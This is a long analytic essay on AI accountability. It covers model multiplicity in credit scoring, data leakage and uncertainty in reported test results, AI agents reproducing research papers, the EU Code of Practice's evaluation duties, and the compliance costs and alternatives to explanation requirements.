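A stored model rejects an applicant every time she submits the same file, whereas a lottery would give her a new draw each time. She also doesn't know that chance helped determine which model was used. Her rejection letter may name her debts as the reason and pass every test of faithfulness to model A, even though model B would have approved her with the same debts. The letter would be hard to call false, but it gives her the impression that her record alone decided the outcome.

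### Averaging, abstaining and choosing

The bank can reduce the role of luck by training many models and averaging their predictions. Suppose an applicant's predicted risk averages 26% over many trainings, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the cutoff is 25%. A single model would approve her in about 37% of trainings. If the runs are independent, the average of 25 models has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points and would approve her about 5% of the time. The bank has to train and store all 25 models. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* warns that training multiple copies is slow and costly, but it is affordable for a small credit model. If the models are points tables with the same lines, their average is also a points table, but an average of 25 decision trees is much harder to read than one tree.

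Abstaining means the bank uses the models' decision only when nearly all of them agree, and sends the remaining applicants to a loan officer. If 120 of 1,000 applicants are sent to the officer and each takes half an hour, the officer needs 60 hours. Minority applicants would be delayed more often, because the models disagree about them more. An officer who sees only the same file may decide just as arbitrarily as the models did, so the bank should let these applicants send further evidence.

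Multiplicity also lets the bank choose among equally accurate models. Suppose model A approves 60% of men and 48% of women, while the equally accurate model B approves 58% and 54%. The bank can adopt B and narrow the gap between men and women without losing accuracy. It can't prove that B is the least discriminatory model available, because listing the whole Rashomon set is generally intractable, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes. If the bank picks the best of 100 models on one set of test cases, part of the improvement will be luck, so it should confirm the result on new loans.

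Choosing B doesn't make individual decisions less arbitrary, and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* cites evidence that imposing fairness targets for groups can make them more arbitrary. A bank can pursue both group fairness and less arbitrary decisions by comparing ways of training, such as different sets of inputs, instead of searching for a random seed that happens to produce a fair model. It can then average several models trained in the fairest way.

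### What a rule can require

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) examines which parts of an AI system's production must be deterministic to meet a given governance requirement, and what trade-offs this involves. The answer depends largely on model size.

| Model | Repeating the training | Records | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model that trains in minutes or hours | An identical model on the same type of machine | Data, code, software versions and seed | From about 25 retrained models |
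| Neural network that trains for days on a few GPUs | One full repeat in deterministic mode, if the dispute justifies it | The same, plus checkpoints | From five to ten retrained models |
| Large language model | Randomly chosen segments only | Hashes of data and code, checkpoints and a log of interruptions | From decisions that change between versions |

The demand in the first row is realistic. *mlf-core* (2021) reports fully deterministic training of XGBoost on a single GPU. The lender must keep the software version along with the data, since a later version may produce different trees.

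Measuring a disagreement rate doesn't require a huge number of models either. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models came close to the result from about two million, provided the set reflected all the important sources of variation. The lender should therefore vary the training data as well as the seed. It should report how often pairs of models disagree and how many applicants get a split result, with separate figures for groups such as women and older people. The rule must fix the number of models and the margin ε, because adding models can increase the number of split results but never reduce it.

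An employer that uses a commercial language model can't retrain it. But whenever the provider replaces the model, the employer can run 1,000 past applications through the old and new versions, several times each, to separate the effect of the update from ordinary variation between runs. If the update would change whether 80 applicants get an interview, the employer should have a person review those 80 before it switches.

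## Reproducing reported test results and research findings

Buyers and regulators of AI systems usually rely on numbers that others report, such as 90% accuracy or a 99% refusal rate for dangerous requests, and rarely rerun or retrain the model themselves. How far they can trust these numbers depends on how well other people can reproduce them. But a reproducible result can still be wrong, as can a reproducible individual decision.

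### Leakage

A test score should measure how well a model will do on cases it has never seen. Leakage is a flaw in the data or the test that makes the score too high, often because information about the test cases reached the model in training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The examples below apply them to a lender's model for predicting default.

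| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | The lender measures accuracy on the borrowers it trained the model on |
| Preparing training and test data together | It fills in missing incomes with an average that includes test borrowers |
| Choosing inputs with the test data | It keeps the ten fields that best predict default among all borrowers |
| Duplicates | The same loan appears in both sets |
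| Illegitimate inputs | The model uses a debt-collection flag that appears only after a default |
| Testing on the past | The lender trains on loans from 2024 and tests on loans from 2022 |
| Related cases | One borrower has a loan in each set |
| Unrepresentative test data | The lender removes borderline borrowers, who are the hardest to judge |

Illegitimate inputs are hard to spot without knowing the field. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. They found reviews that documented leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They consider this a lower bound because most of the reviews examined only the papers' text, not their code.

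Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. Of the 124 papers they found, 12 predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models did better than logistic regression, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. In another, they had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, complex models did no better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

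All four papers appeared in leading journals. Their code was available, but anyone who had merely rerun it would probably have confirmed the wrong results. Requiring code and data makes it possible to find such errors, but someone still has to look for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which researchers must argue that their results are free of leakage. The sheet would have exposed the errors in all four papers, although its inventors already knew about those errors. Without the code, reviewers can't tell whether the answers are true. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem and recommends the same sheets.

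With language models, leakage is often contamination, where the training text includes the test questions. A model that has memorized the answers to 50 of 500 questions and gets 78% of the others right scores (50 + 0.78 × 450) / 500, or 80.2%. To prevent this, test writers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter out any document containing it. The filter misses copies of the questions posted without the string.

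### Selected runs, hidden settings and weak comparisons

A developer can also get an inflated score without leakage. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of ten runs will average about 82.3%. If the developer reports only that run and compares it with a single run of an equally good rival, its model will typically seem to lead by more than two points.

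The number of attempts at each task can matter even more. A measure called pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts would score 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) on pass@5 if the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard. Pass@5 is a sensible measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but the single-attempt rate is more relevant to a customer who needs the right answer the first time.

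Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can rerun published research from its code and data. In December 2025 its developers reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their standard scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's. Correcting grading errors and removing an impossible task raised the 78% score to 95%. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard scaffold and almost 10 points less with Anthropic's. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the scaffold, and most published evaluations don't disclose the one they used.

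Comparing new methods with poorly tuned earlier ones is an older problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which new methods often did no better than earlier ones once researchers had tuned the latter more thoroughly.

### The error margin of a score

Even a fairly conducted test contains only a sample of the possible questions. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.5 points, either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. This assumes the questions are independent. If several questions concern the same text, the margin is usually wider.

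Suppose model A scores 82% and model B 80% on the same 500 questions, with 40 questions that only A answers correctly and 30 that only B does. By the method used earlier for the two credit models, the standard error of A's two-point lead is √(40 + 30) / 500, or 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1.3 to 5.3, so the lead may not recur on new questions. Even if A's true lead is exactly two points, B would match or beat A on about one in eight new sets of 500 questions. If the models disagreed at the same rate on a longer test, it would need about 1,350 questions for the interval around a two-point lead to exclude zero.

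Running the same questions again helps less than one might expect. For n questions and k runs, the squared standard error is

(variation between questions + variation between runs / k) / n.

For a single run at 80% accuracy, the two kinds of variation add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If variation between runs accounts for 0.06 of this, ten runs reduce the margin from 3.5 points to 2.9. Reducing it below about 2.8 points requires more questions, however many runs are added.

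Many researchers report no margin of error. Kapoor and Narayanan found no significance test or measure of uncertainty in 9 of the 12 civil-war papers. One paper reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model tested on only 11 outbreaks of war, for which Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

### What conferences have required

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility program in 2019. The organizers expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers on new algorithms. They also required all authors to fill in a checklist and invited volunteers to reproduce the results of accepted papers. According to Pineau and colleagues, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74% in 2019.

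The effect of the checklist is harder to judge. For 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined the measures and statistics they used, yet for 36% they answered that error bars didn't apply to their results. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues, who include the program's organizers, had no conclusive evidence that the checklist improved the quality of papers.

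Help from the original authors may matter more than documentation. Pineau and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who were confident in their results may have been more willing to help, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect of their help.

By 2025 most authors shared code, but much of it was incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Eighty-seven papers came with code, but the agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8 papers. The agent also reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged 1.7% to be incorrect.

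Another AI-based check found an average of 5.9 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021, according to a Chinese news report by 程 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*. The rise gives no sign that checklists have solved the problem, but it doesn't prove that they are useless, because longer or more complex papers could explain the increase.

Conferences are now trying to reward people who check results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced the conference's first official track for reproducibility studies. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and the track is as open to careful studies that fail to reproduce a result as to those that confirm one. *Position* (2025) goes further and argues that conferences should have a track for refutations and critiques.

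### AI agents that reproduce papers

Agents can check far more papers than volunteers can, but their success depends heavily on what researchers released with the paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, with the target, tolerance and computing budget fixed in advance.

| What the authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
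|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

In a larger sample of 687 papers from the same conference, only 33% had released all three. But missing material doesn't explain every failure. The agents' failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was to write a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The study didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

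Results in other fields vary with the difficulty of the task. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, an agent reproduced 20 of 33 biomedical papers (61%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 76%). In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the strongest agents worked on social science papers without the original code, and over 40% of the estimates they produced matched the papers' estimates exactly after rounding. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks across 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the results.

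A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 90 of 100 papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 40% of the sound ones and none of the other 10. It will fail on 64 papers, 54 of them sound. A conference that rejected every paper the agent couldn't reproduce would mostly reject sound papers.

Two projects tried this on papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. In a 19-day public event, participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 papers. In 23% of the papers, they marked at least one claim as false or contested. Different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, which is a good reason to require a second attempt before accusing anyone of an error.

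The company SAI audited the 168 papers chosen for talks. Its agents confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only 8. These counts are out of 105 completed attempts according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims according to the report by 程. Common causes of failure were missing files and broken software. Four papers relied on models that were no longer available. One paper advertised training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had 6.31% trained. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900.

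Reading a paper for errors is much cheaper than running its experiments, and AI systems have become very good at it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured what share of errors these systems detect in policy evaluation research. The best found about 30% in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. A regulator could use an AI system to screen every submitted report, then pay for full reproductions of those it flags and of a random sample of the rest.

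### What the EU asks of tests on the most capable models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code is voluntary, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying duties since 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

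Providers that sign the code must make their model evaluations reproducible, which the code defines as the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. A provider can show this through a successful reproduction by an independent party, or by securely giving enough data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The code doesn't specify how close "consistent" results must be. It lists large samples, significance tests, repeated runs and respect for canary strings only as examples of signs that a test is valid. A provider could therefore argue that it complied without reporting an error margin.

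The reporting duties are firmer. Before it releases a model, a provider must normally tell the AI Office how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and what it did to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the provider graded 10% of outputs wrongly, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 30 would raise the chance to 96%.

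The duty to bring out a model's full abilities, which the code calls elicitation, matters because safety tests reverse the usual incentive to score high. A developer trying to show that its model can't help build a weapon wants a low score. The change from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench shows how much ability a poor scaffold can hide. The code therefore requires providers to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model.

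The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Providers must publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. It lists disclosures such as flexible limits on text length in hacking tests and pass@5 results in weapons tests. These details help readers interpret a score but are not enough to rerun a test.

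### Open tests, secret tests and controlled access

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, found several of the grading errors in CORE-Bench. But developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information. Keeping a test secret avoids both problems, but then the public has to trust whoever wrote and graded it.

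One compromise is to divide the questions at random, publish half and have an independent body keep the rest secret. Suppose a model scores 88% on 500 public questions and 80% on 500 secret ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3.5 to 12.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and contamination is a likely explanation. The secret half must stay secret after the test, which is difficult if the provider runs the model on its own servers and can read every question.

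The EU code forbids providers from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' pre-release tests without the evaluators' permission. Independent evaluators must take part in those tests unless the model is similar to one already assessed as safe or the provider can't find anyone qualified. They need enough computing power for repeated runs and enough time, which the code suggests should be at least 20 business days in most cases.

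After releasing a model, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to any chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is a good approach for dangerous tests because evaluators can publish the score and an outline of their methods without publishing the questions. Its weakness is that providers choose the evaluators, although they must publish their selection criteria.

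### The minimum for a reported result

A regulator can ask for the following whenever a firm relies on a test score:

- A fixed test version. The firm identifies the questions and grading rules by version number and hash. If someone corrects a grading error, the test gets a new version number, and the firm regrades every model it compares.
- Full settings. These include the exact model version, prompts, scaffold, tools, attempts per task and limits on text length, as well as the hardware and software, which can also shift a score. The firm describes how much it tuned each rival.
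- The number of runs. The firm reports every run, with the average and the spread, and explains why it discarded any.
- The error margin. For a claim that one model is better than another, this means the margin of the difference between them.
- An outside party able to rerun the test. The firm names an independent body that has access to the test and the model, and guarantees this access for a stated period even if it retires the model.

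The regulator should also decide in advance what counts as a failed replication. If a firm reports 80% on 500 questions and the outside party uses 500 new questions of the same kind, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 5 points, so a score of 77% would not contradict the firm's claim. To detect a drop of two points, each test would need about 3,100 questions.

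## Weighing what strict requirements cost and what can replace them

Recomputing reasons, storing checkpoints and having outsiders rerun tests all cost money, and opponents of strict rules argue that the expense slows the development of useful AI. A firm may have to use a less accurate model, pay for extra computing, or hire people to write and check documents. It may also decide that a product isn't worth launching. Each of these problems needs its own remedy. Shorter forms, for example, won't help a bank that isn't allowed to use its best model, and a start-up that can't afford a lawyer won't benefit from a faster deterministic mode.

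### One lender's sums

In an example with invented figures, a lender makes 10,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default. With a points table, 5.0% of its borrowers default, and with a complex model 4.7% do. That is 470 defaults instead of 500, so the complex model saves 30 × $6,000, or $180,000 a year. The lender then has to subtract the extra cost of explaining the complex model rather than the table.

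| Extra cost of explaining the complex model | Per year |
|---|---|
| Half an analyst's time, to group inputs and maintain the reasons | $70,000 |
| Outside audit of a sample of refusal notices | $50,000 |
| Validation before launch ($120,000 over three years) | $40,000 |
| Computing | $300 |
| Total | $160,300 |

Computing costs almost nothing here. Calculating exact Shapley values for 5,000 refusals, with 20 groups of inputs and 100 comparison applicants, takes about 524 billion runs of the model (2²⁰ × 100 × 5,000). At a million runs a second and $2 an hour, that takes 146 hours and costs $291. Computing costs matter much more for a large language model, which can run from a tenth to several times slower in deterministic mode.

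After paying for tested explanations, the lender keeps $19,700 of the $180,000 that the complex model saves. Banning complex models would therefore cost it $19,700 compared with a rule that allows them with tested explanations, but $180,000 compared with no rule at all. The complex model saves $18 per loan, while most of the cost of explaining it is fixed, so the lender needs about 8,900 loans a year to break even. A bank with 100,000 loans would save $1.8 million, and explaining the model would take only a small share of that.

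The saving is also uncertain. Suppose that in testing, the points table approved 80 defaulters whom the complex model rejected, and the complex model approved 50 whom the points table rejected. The difference of 30 has a standard error of √(80 + 50), or 11.4, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 52 defaults, a saving of $46,000 to $314,000. At the low end, the lender would lose about $114,000 a year by using the complex model and explaining it properly.

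Default rates leave out the people whom a model wrongly refuses. In the earlier comparison on 10,000 borrowers, the complex model approved 20 more bad loans than the simple one but wrongly refused 70 fewer people. If a bad loan loses the lender $6,000 and a good one earns it $1,500, the complex model adds $120,000 in losses and $105,000 in earnings, so the lender would prefer the simple model. A regulator should also count what the borrowers gain. If each of the 70 borrowers gains $1,000 from having the loan, lender and borrowers together are $55,000 better off with the complex model.

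The weighing should also count the value of explanations. Suppose 1% of the 5,000 refusals rest on a wrong entry in the file, and a clear letter lets half of those 50 people correct the entry, get a loan and repay it. If each loan is worth $2,500 to the lender and borrower together, the letters are worth $62,500 a year. This benefit of the duty to explain doesn't require a complex model, but a list of compliance costs leaves it out.

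### How much transparency a regulator should demand

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies this question with an economic model of a lender and a regulator with different goals. The lender wants accurate predictions. The regulator might also want a small gap in scores between minority applicants and others. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, so it looks at a summary, a linear regression that approximates the model's predictions from a few inputs. It can either allow only models simple enough for the summary to describe completely, or allow complex models and dictate the weights in the summary, leaving the lender free to choose everything else.

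The researchers assume that both sides measure errors by their squares and that the regulator knows the population as well as the lender does. Where the two sides disagree about what the scores should be, the regulator then does better by allowing complex models if

error in summarizing the disagreement < error in summarizing the regulator's own ideal model.

The left side is the part of the lender's self-interest that the audit misses, and the right side is the accuracy lost by using a simple model.

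The invented model from earlier sections, risk = 5 + 5L + 5D + 20LD + 10M, shows how this works. Suppose half of applicants have a low income (L) and half have high debt (D), independently of each other. The best simple sum is then 15L + 15D + 10M, which is wrong by 5 points for every applicant, a squared error of 25. If the lender can shift its complex model by 3 points per applicant without changing the summary, the hidden squared error is 9, and the regulator should still allow the complex model. With a possible shift of 6 points, the hidden squared error rises to 36, and the regulator should insist on the simple sum.

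Blattner and her co-authors also tested the two policies on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model used decision trees and 518 inputs, and their simple model was a linear regression on five inputs. With each model, they approved anyone whose predicted probability of repayment was at least 85%.

| What the regulator requires | How much likelier approval was for non-minority applicants |
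|---|---|
| Nothing (complex model) | 4.5 points |
| A simple model | About 3.5 points |
| A complex model with a general summary | 0.9 points |
| A complex model with a targeted summary | About 0 |

The general summary used the five inputs that best predict repayment. The targeted one used the five that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority, because that is where the lender and the regulator want different things. Both versions of the complex model also predicted repayment considerably better than the simple model. In a second test, the regulator cared only about losses in a recession, and again both the lender and the regulator preferred a complex model with a summary.

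The simple model was a weak comparison, though. A regression on five inputs can't fit curved relationships, and the additive models described earlier usually come much closer to the best complex models on credit data. The researchers also had to infer minority status from names and addresses. Their result is good evidence for using targeted audits to find discrimination or supervise a firm. It doesn't address whether a refused applicant should get reasons, because the researchers' model doesn't include giving applicants explanations.

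### Whether explanations can harm customers

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, put the customer at the center. Two firms sell a product based on AI, such as a loan, and compete on quality, price and explanations. Apart from a fixed amount, a customer values a firm's product at

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, and p is the price. ξ is the share of the decision that the firm explains, d is the distance between the firm's way of explaining and the one she needs, and t is what a poor fit costs her. If t is $100 and d is 0.6, she loses $45 when the firm explains a quarter of the decision and nothing when it explains everything.

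Full explanations help her directly, but they also remove a difference between the firms. Customers who no longer prefer one firm's explanations choose by price, so the firms undercut each other. With some combinations of costs, both then make losses and leave the market, and everyone is worse off. The title refers to this harm, but the results overall are less alarming. In the same model, requiring some level of explanation generally raises total welfare, or at least doesn't lower it, compared with leaving explanations optional.

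Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations cost nothing and never reduce accuracy, so their result doesn't depend on the usual objections to explanation duties. But they also assume that every customer buys from one of the two firms. This leaves out refused applicants, whom credit notice laws largely exist to protect, and who might use an explanation to correct a wrong entry or uncover discrimination. Existing duties also require much less than full explanation, and the commentary to Regulation B discourages lenders from giving more than four reasons. The paper is a fair warning against requiring full explanation, but it gives little reason to stop requiring lenders to state a few true reasons for a refusal.

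### Estimates of the AI Act's paperwork

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced the official estimate of the AI Act's compliance costs for the European Commission, in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They based their figures on the time each new task would take. They estimated that the requirements for training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness would together add about 17% to the cost of an AI system at a company that met none of them already.

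The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used this work to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), members of the original research team objected that the Center had applied the 17% to all AI spending. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which their study assumed to be 10% of the total. On that assumption, the cost is at most 1.7% of AI spending, and the five-year total falls from €31 billion to about €3 billion. A Commission official also called the Center's figures "largely overstated", according to Tech Monitor.

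The critics had a better point about quality management systems, the written procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must follow. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's estimate, said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that his figure included the cost of these systems. Commission staff had left it out because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. CEPS puts the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Even with the lower setup cost, spread over three years, the total is about €136,000 a year. That would eliminate the remaining gain of the lender in the example if it built its own model. But a points table trained on data could require the same system, so the lender might not avoid this cost by choosing a readable model.

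Later figures differ just as widely. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites the German AI Association's 2025 estimate of €300,000 a year in operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. For large general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with even the strictest draft would cost only 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. Both sources were arguing for a position, since the magazine article claims that the Act is backfiring and The Future Society was calling for tougher rules. But the figures are compatible, because €300,000 is a large expense for a start-up and a negligible one for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model.

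Nobody has yet measured the real cost of the high-risk duties, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected to save businesses at least €225 million a year through changes that include simpler technical documentation for smaller firms. None of the totals separates the cost of explanations from the cost of cleaning data, testing accuracy and much else.

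### What happened after the GDPR

The best measurements of products that firms never launched concern the GDPR. Janßen, Kesler and their co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022) summarizes their findings. In the year before the law took effect, about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter, and immediately afterwards about 600,000 did. The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3.3%, so users lost little that they were using.

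The drop in new apps mattered more. Launches fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that eventually succeeded fell by about 40%. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also lead to fewer successes. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had developed an app but not launched it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, uses a model of supply and demand to estimate that the law reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, and new apps did become less intrusive. Weighted by use, the share that requested sensitive data fell from 57% to 47%.

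Investment fell too. A study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the monthly number of venture capital deals in the EU dropped by 26.1% relative to the United States in the year after GDPR took effect, and by about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data (INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). The effect was strongest in the first six months. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues, found that American investors made fewer European deals but partly made up for this by investing alongside other firms, often with a European firm in the lead.

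These effects are large, but they come from the GDPR as a whole, which brought stricter rules on consent, deletion and data transfers, along with heavy fines. Its right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions with serious effects, which a game or flashlight app never makes. The studies therefore can't show that explanation duties deter anyone. They do show that a law with high fixed costs can discourage small firms from trying, and a badly designed explanation duty could do the same.

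Vague wording can add to the cost. The investment researchers suggest that some investors held back because nobody knew which forms of compliance the authorities would accept. When the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, it similarly warned that missing standards and late appointments of authorities could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. Its staff also reported that businesses often wanted clearer guidance more than different rules. A strict duty that specifies the method, the test and the pass mark may therefore cost a firm less than a mild one that requires "meaningful" explanations.

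### Evidence that duties can help

American credit scoring offers the longest experience with a duty to explain. Lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and over the same period statistical scoring became the normal way to decide on consumer credit. The duty clearly didn't stop scoring from spreading, though nobody knows how fast it would have spread otherwise. Mohammadi and colleagues report that American rules on giving reasons pushed the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that are easier to explain and audit.

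That shows firms adapting, but not necessarily gaining. Direct evidence that companies earned more because a law made them explain themselves is hard to find. The closest evidence concerns firms and researchers who chose to look inside their models, as in Rudin's work on the New York power grid, described earlier. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, explanations can raise both firms' profits when only one firm offers them, because they give customers a reason to choose between otherwise similar products.

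The case that reproducibility brings benefits is stronger. It lets engineers replay failures, and it can also make training more stable. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another trains the model on them, and small numerical differences between the two programs can destabilize training. In an experiment described in Horace He's article on varying outputs, training ran smoothly without the usual correction for these differences when both programs calculated exactly the same numbers. Without identical numbers or the correction, the model's performance collapsed partway through.

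Strict requirements can hinder development, especially when they ban the most accurate model or impose the same fixed cost on small firms as on large ones. There is little evidence, however, that a duty to give reasons has done so. A regulator that still wants to avoid that risk can replace some explanations with other safeguards, as long as it knows which purposes each safeguard serves.

### Waivers with conditions

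The most developed proposal for such safeguards is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who wrote it in their own names, begin by noting that under existing guidance, banks should apply the most demanding checks to the riskiest models, and a model counts as riskier if nobody can explain it. The models that are hardest to explain therefore face the strictest demands for explanation.

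They would first sort uses into tiers by risk. A model that decides on loans would need much better explanations than one that sorts internal mail. Banks would then have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones, including under unusual conditions. A supervisor could waive the standard for explanations for a model that falls somewhat short of it, but only if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. For the lender in the example, an interval from 8 to 52 fewer defaults might be unambiguous, but a supervisor would have to decide whether the improvement was significant enough.

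A waiver would require the bank, and sometimes an outside party, to test frequently whether the model's outputs stay consistent. It would also require automatic circuit breakers to stop the model in extreme situations, for instance if its approval rate moved by ten percentage points in a day. The bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly once a flaw appeared. A bank that switches off its only credit model can't lend, so it would need a tested replacement. The points table that the complex model replaced is an obvious candidate.

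Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would limit complex models used for this purpose with a stricter output floor. The existing floor, set by the Basel III standards, prevents a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Suppose the formula gives $100 million and the bank's model gives $60 million. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank would have to hold $4.8 million based on its model alone, $5.8 million under the existing floor, and $6.8 million under a stricter floor of 85%. The bank could still use its model, but would gain less if the model underestimated risk.

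These measures work well for supervising a firm, because they limit the damage from a bad model even if nobody finds out why it was bad. A log of when a circuit breaker tripped would also help an accident investigator. But the measures give a refused applicant nothing to contest or correct. An output floor wouldn't reveal discrimination, since a bank can hold plenty of capital and still refuse people by postcode. A waiver should therefore never cover the reasons in a refusal notice.

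### Guidance without obligations

American bank regulators took a looser approach in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011 that had shaped how banks test and document their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text.

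OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticize a bank for not following it. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* adds that examiners can still act when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

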